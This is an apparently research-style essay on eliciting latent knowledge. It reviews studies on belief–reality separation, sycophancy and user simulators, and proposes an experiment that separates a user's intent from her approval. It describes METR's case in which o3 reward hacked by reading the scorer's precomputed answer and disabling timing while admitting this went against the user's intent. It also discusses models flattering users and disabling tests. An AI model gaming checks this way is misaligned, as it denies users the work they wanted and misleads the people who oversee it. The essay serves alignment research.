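### How a model keeps belief and reality apart

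In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the mechanism language models use to separate someone's belief from the facts. Their prompts resemble "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes a sentence about what Anna thinks with "blue" and a sentence about the cup itself with "red".

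The researchers found a small part of the network's activity, called a slot, that holds the colour. Copying it from a prompt about a different colour changes the model's answer. A slot located using only questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 89 to 95% of its usual effect. The slot therefore doesn't determine whether the answer concerns Anna's belief or the cup's true colour. Another small component, the router, does that at the point where the question ends. Copying a belief router from another prompt made the model give the colour Anna believed instead of the true one in every test case, without bringing over the other prompt's colour. Belief and reality have different routers, and each had little effect in the other's place.

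In these models, a direct translator and a human simulator would share nearly all their components and differ in which router they use. This is closer to Christiano's 2021 picture, in which both heads use an existing model of people, than to one in which the reporter has to build its own. If the two routers are about equally easy to specify, simplicity gives little reason to expect one reporter over the other.

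But the prompts state both colours in plain English, so the model does not have to translate from alien concepts. The experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and a few sentence patterns. Steele and colleagues cite companion work that finds the same arrangement for counterfactual, fictional and temporal statements. Neither list includes statements about what someone wants, so it is unknown whether "Anna wants the cup to be blue" would have its own router.

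Related work also suggests that models represent what people believe separately from what is true, though it is less clear what a "truth" probe detects. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied probes trained on outside true-or-false data to models' own answers. It suggests that the probes detect what a model believes, which can differ from the truth, and finds that this signal predicts when the model will retract an answer. A model's beliefs are nearly what ELK aims to elicit.

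*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) more cautiously notes that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. It also reports that a probe for what people of a given era believed points in a direction almost unrelated to the truth probe's. We would expect this result if a model stored human opinion separately from fact.

A model can also learn to keep what it knows out of its answers. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered the word both from the model's answers and from its internal activity. A single English word is an easy case, because the model and the researchers already share the concept.

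### Knowing the user's intention and acting against it

The most direct evidence about intent comes from one of several cases of cheating described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the scoring software's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to take almost no time.

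METR then asked o3 about one of its cheating plans: "Does the above plan or action adhere to the user's intention in this task?" The model answered no 10 times out of 10. This result covers only one plan, and METR reports that on some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its actions did match the user's intention.

METR also varied the instructions for one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in more than half of the runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

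Clearer instructions made little difference, so this looks like the agent that knows what Maria wanted but scores its plans by what she will believe. A model can therefore get the content question right, at least in what it says, without making the answer its goal.

o3's goal is less clear. A program scored its work, so the cheating shows that o3 tended to seek high scores, but not necessarily a person's approval. METR notes that o3 received no reward during these tests, and treats the cheating as evidence of what training had taught the model to do.

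The test also doesn't distinguish a translator from a human simulator. When METR asked its question, the cheating plan was in the transcript, where any careful reader could find it. A model that reported what Maria wanted would answer no, and so would a model that predicted what an observer would say after reading the transcript. A test can distinguish the two only if the model has a fact that the observer lacks. METR didn't look at o3's internal activity in this test, so the claim that "o3 knew" rests on what o3 said.

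A model's general promises are weaker evidence of what it will do than its answers about a particular plan. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions about their own conduct with what they do, on tests including flattery and reward hacking. The predictions were stable, with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95 when the researchers split them into halves and compared the two. But predictions about flattery made from an abstract description had a correlation of about zero with the models' measured behaviour, while those made after seeing the actual test items had a correlation of 0.31. So if Maria asks an agent whether it would ever disable a test, she learns little from a consistent "no".

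### Helpfulness without labels

If a pretrained model already has a concept of doing what people want, developers might be able to bring it out without collecting ratings. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried something close to this. Their method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the pretrained model can predict from one another. Writing yᵢ for the label on example xᵢ, the main part of the score is

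the sum over all i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

In one illustration, a model that has labelled honesty as more harmless than lying can use that label to predict that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Labels that follow one concept the model already has therefore score higher than labels that follow no single concept.

One task was to judge which of two replies to a request was more helpful and harmless. A model trained on labels from this method agreed with the majority of four people 68.0% of the time, while the same model trained on human labels, each from only one person, agreed 65.5% of the time. So the model's own concept predicts a group's approval slightly better than one rater's labels do. The result doesn't show whether the preferred reply gave the person who made the request what they wanted. Wen and colleagues hope that such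 methods will keep AI systems acting as humans intend, but this test can't distinguish intent from approval because it uses the majority's approval as the standard.

They also built a task that they expected the model to fail. To represent the taste of someone who likes poems about the sun, they labeled a poem as better whenever it contained the word "sun". The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than guessing. The preference is easy to state, but nothing in the model's concept of a good poem points to it. In the same way, a model can't infer what a person privately wants without some evidence of it.

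*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects such methods to the simplicity arguments. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and shows that maximising it amounts to minimising description length when the pretrained model supplies the prior. Searching for coherent labels therefore means searching for labels that are short to describe, given what the model learned in pretraining. On this account, common ideas of helpfulness have a shorter description in these models than a private taste for the sun does. The account also fits the failures that Canavan and colleagues found, since a political labelling may be shorter to describe than a factual one. It is still unclear whether what Maria wanted would be shorter to describe than how she will rate the result, because nobody has used these methods on cases where the two differ.

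### Changing the evaluator

Another approach still aims for approval but changes whose approval counts. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, then describe a better evaluator when they use the model. They present this partly as a response to ELK and hope to draw on what the model knows about an ideal evaluator.

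In one arithmetic test, a user offers an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model judges whether it is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model earns a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* measures how easily the evaluator is pleased. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label indicated which kind of evaluator the model faced. When *s* is 1.5, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 50% more reward than rejecting it.

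The researchers then gave the model a label for an evaluator with *s* set to 0, stricter than any in training. On average, it wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% after training with shuffled labels. Models from six of the nine training runs responded strongly to the label, while the other three continued to flatter the user.

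In the second test, the model learned from politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When the researchers then asked for unbiased articles, the model scored 64.8% on a measure of even-handedness, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels. It had scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels prevented only part of the drop. Harris and colleagues also advise caution because the model that graded the results came from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles.

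The arithmetic result supports the idea that a model can separate a fact from what will please a particular listener, but the training helped it do so. Whenever *s* was below 1, the truth already earned more reward than flattery, and the strict label only extended that pattern. The model could also do the arithmetic. A label such as "this reviewer reads every line" might make Maria's agent repair her code for the same reason. A reviewer who notices what no real reviewer could is harder to predict, because the model would need the translation again. The method also doesn't test differences in what users want, since every user in the test wants the same judgement.

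### Simulated users with a goal and a rating

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (October 2026) trained models to play the user in conversations with an AI assistant. Their setup keeps the user's goal separate from the user's rating. Each simulated user can receive a statement of its goal before the first message. After every assistant reply, the simulated user privately writes a thought, a reaction and a rating from 1 to 5.

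In their example, the user wants help creating a browser extension. The ratings go from 2 to 1 to 5 while the goal stays the same. The reply rated 5 fixes a formatting error, but the extension is still unfinished. A rating for a single reply isn't meant to measure whether the user has reached the goal, and it doesn't in this example.

The private thoughts may also consider only what a user could observe and judge, such as formatting or a missed instruction, which makes each simulated user a human simulator in the ELK sense. Naous and colleagues chose this rule for realism, which is sensible for imitating users. But they also use the ratings as a reward for training assistants, and report results that match those from a separate judge model with less than half the compute. This trains the assistant to please someone who can't see hidden mistakes.

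The data can't show how people's goals and ratings relate, because a language model wrote both after reading the conversations. The simulators' ratings correlated at 0.39 to 0.45 with the language model's ratings. The researchers also report that their simulators agree better with real users' ratings than prompted models of the same size do.

Steele and colleagues train one probe for belief and another for reality, then test whether the two differ inside the model. This is the closest any study described here comes to making the same comparison between what a user wanted and how the user will rate the result.

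### An experiment that would test the transfer

An experiment could settle whether a result about the diamond carries over to intent by asking the same model both kinds of question. The researchers would freeze a language model's weights, so that its knowledge of code and people stays fixed, and then give it records of requests like Maria's. Each record would include the program before and after, the messages, and whatever the user saw.

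A script would create simulated users, half of whom want correct due dates and half of whom want a screen of passing tests for a demonstration. All of them type "get the tests passing", but their earlier messages contain enough information to infer which goal each one has. A user gives a high rating when what she sees leads her to believe she got what she wanted.

The researchers would train three small heads on top of the frozen model, one to predict whether the due dates are right, one to predict what the user wanted, and one to predict whether she got it. In training, users would see both the code change and the screen, so they would give high ratings exactly when they got what they wanted. In testing, some users would see only the screen or only the agent's report.

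The simplest version trains the third head only on users who want correct dates, with an agent that either repairs the code or does nothing. Four aims then fit every training label but lead to different answers on the test cases. The table lists the answer to "Did she get what she wanted?" under each aim.

| Test case | What she wanted | Her rating | The bug being gone | The literal request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
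| Wants dates; test disabled; sees a green screen | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wants dates; code repaired; an unrelated fault turns the screen red | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Wants a green screen; test disabled; sees a green screen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wants dates; nothing changed; sees only a false report of success | No | Yes | No | No |

A second version adds cases in which the agent openly disables the test. Users who want correct dates rate this low, so the ratings don't track whether the agent met the literal request. Users who want a green screen rate it high, so the ratings don't track whether the bug is gone either. Only intent and approval still fit the training data. Since the labels can't distinguish between these two, the head's answers on the hidden cases depend on other biases in training.

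The due-date head is the control because, on the same records, it could learn either to report what the model knows or to simulate a human's answer, as in the original ELK problem. Comparing the three heads would distinguish the main hypotheses about how the model represents people and the world.

| Hypothesis | Are the dates right? | What did she want? | Did she get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and wants are both easy to reach, and satisfaction is as easy to compute as a rating | The truth | Her want | The truth |
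| Translation and wants are both easy to reach, but a rating is easier still | The truth | Her want | Her rating |
| Wants are easy to reach but translation is hard | Her belief | Her want | Her rating |
| Translation is easy but the model doesn't represent wants | The truth | Near guessing | Her rating |

The second row is the result to look for, because a model that gave it would answer truthfully about the code and about Maria and still learn her approval instead of her intent. Solving ELK for the diamond would then not have been enough. If the model gave the result in the first row, the simplicity arguments for truthful reporting would have carried over, at least for this model and these wants.

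A proper test of the content question would include some agents that persuade the user to accept a green screen, and would take the training labels from a note she wrote beforehand. A head that has learned what she originally wanted will still answer "correct dates".

The experiment could also estimate the description length of each target. The researchers would train one head on each target from scratch, using only cases in which satisfaction and ratings differ. Before training on each new label, they would record the probability p that the head gives to the correct answer, then add up −log₂ p over all the labels. If p is 0.5 for the first 40 labels and 0.99 for the next 960, the total is 40 + 960 × 0.0145, or about 54 bits. The target with the lower total is easier to learn with this kind of training, which matters more here than the length of the shortest possible description.

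Some controls follow from the earlier failures. As many users should want a green screen as want correct dates, or a probe could score well by reporting the more common one. The wording should vary so that a head can't succeed by matching repeated words. The model should have at least 7 billion parameters, since Steele and colleagues found that smaller ones often can't track what a character has seen. Before any training, the researchers should check that the model can find the disabled test in the code when someone points it to the right file, because a head can't report a fact that the model has missed.

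The script also makes the wants certain, which no experiment on real people could do. This avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise, so a good result would show only that a model can learn to serve wants that are already definite.

None of the heads shows what an agent would pursue. To test this, the researchers would fine-tune a copy of the model on the ratings and give it new requests where it can disable a test without anyone seeing. They would record the heads' answers, the agent's own answer to the question METR asked, and what the agent does to the code. If simplicity determines what a system aims at as well as what a head reports, the agents that disable tests should be copies of the same models whose third head follows ratings. If agents disable tests even where all three heads answer correctly, the model had the knowledge and training on ratings still produced the wrong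 aim.
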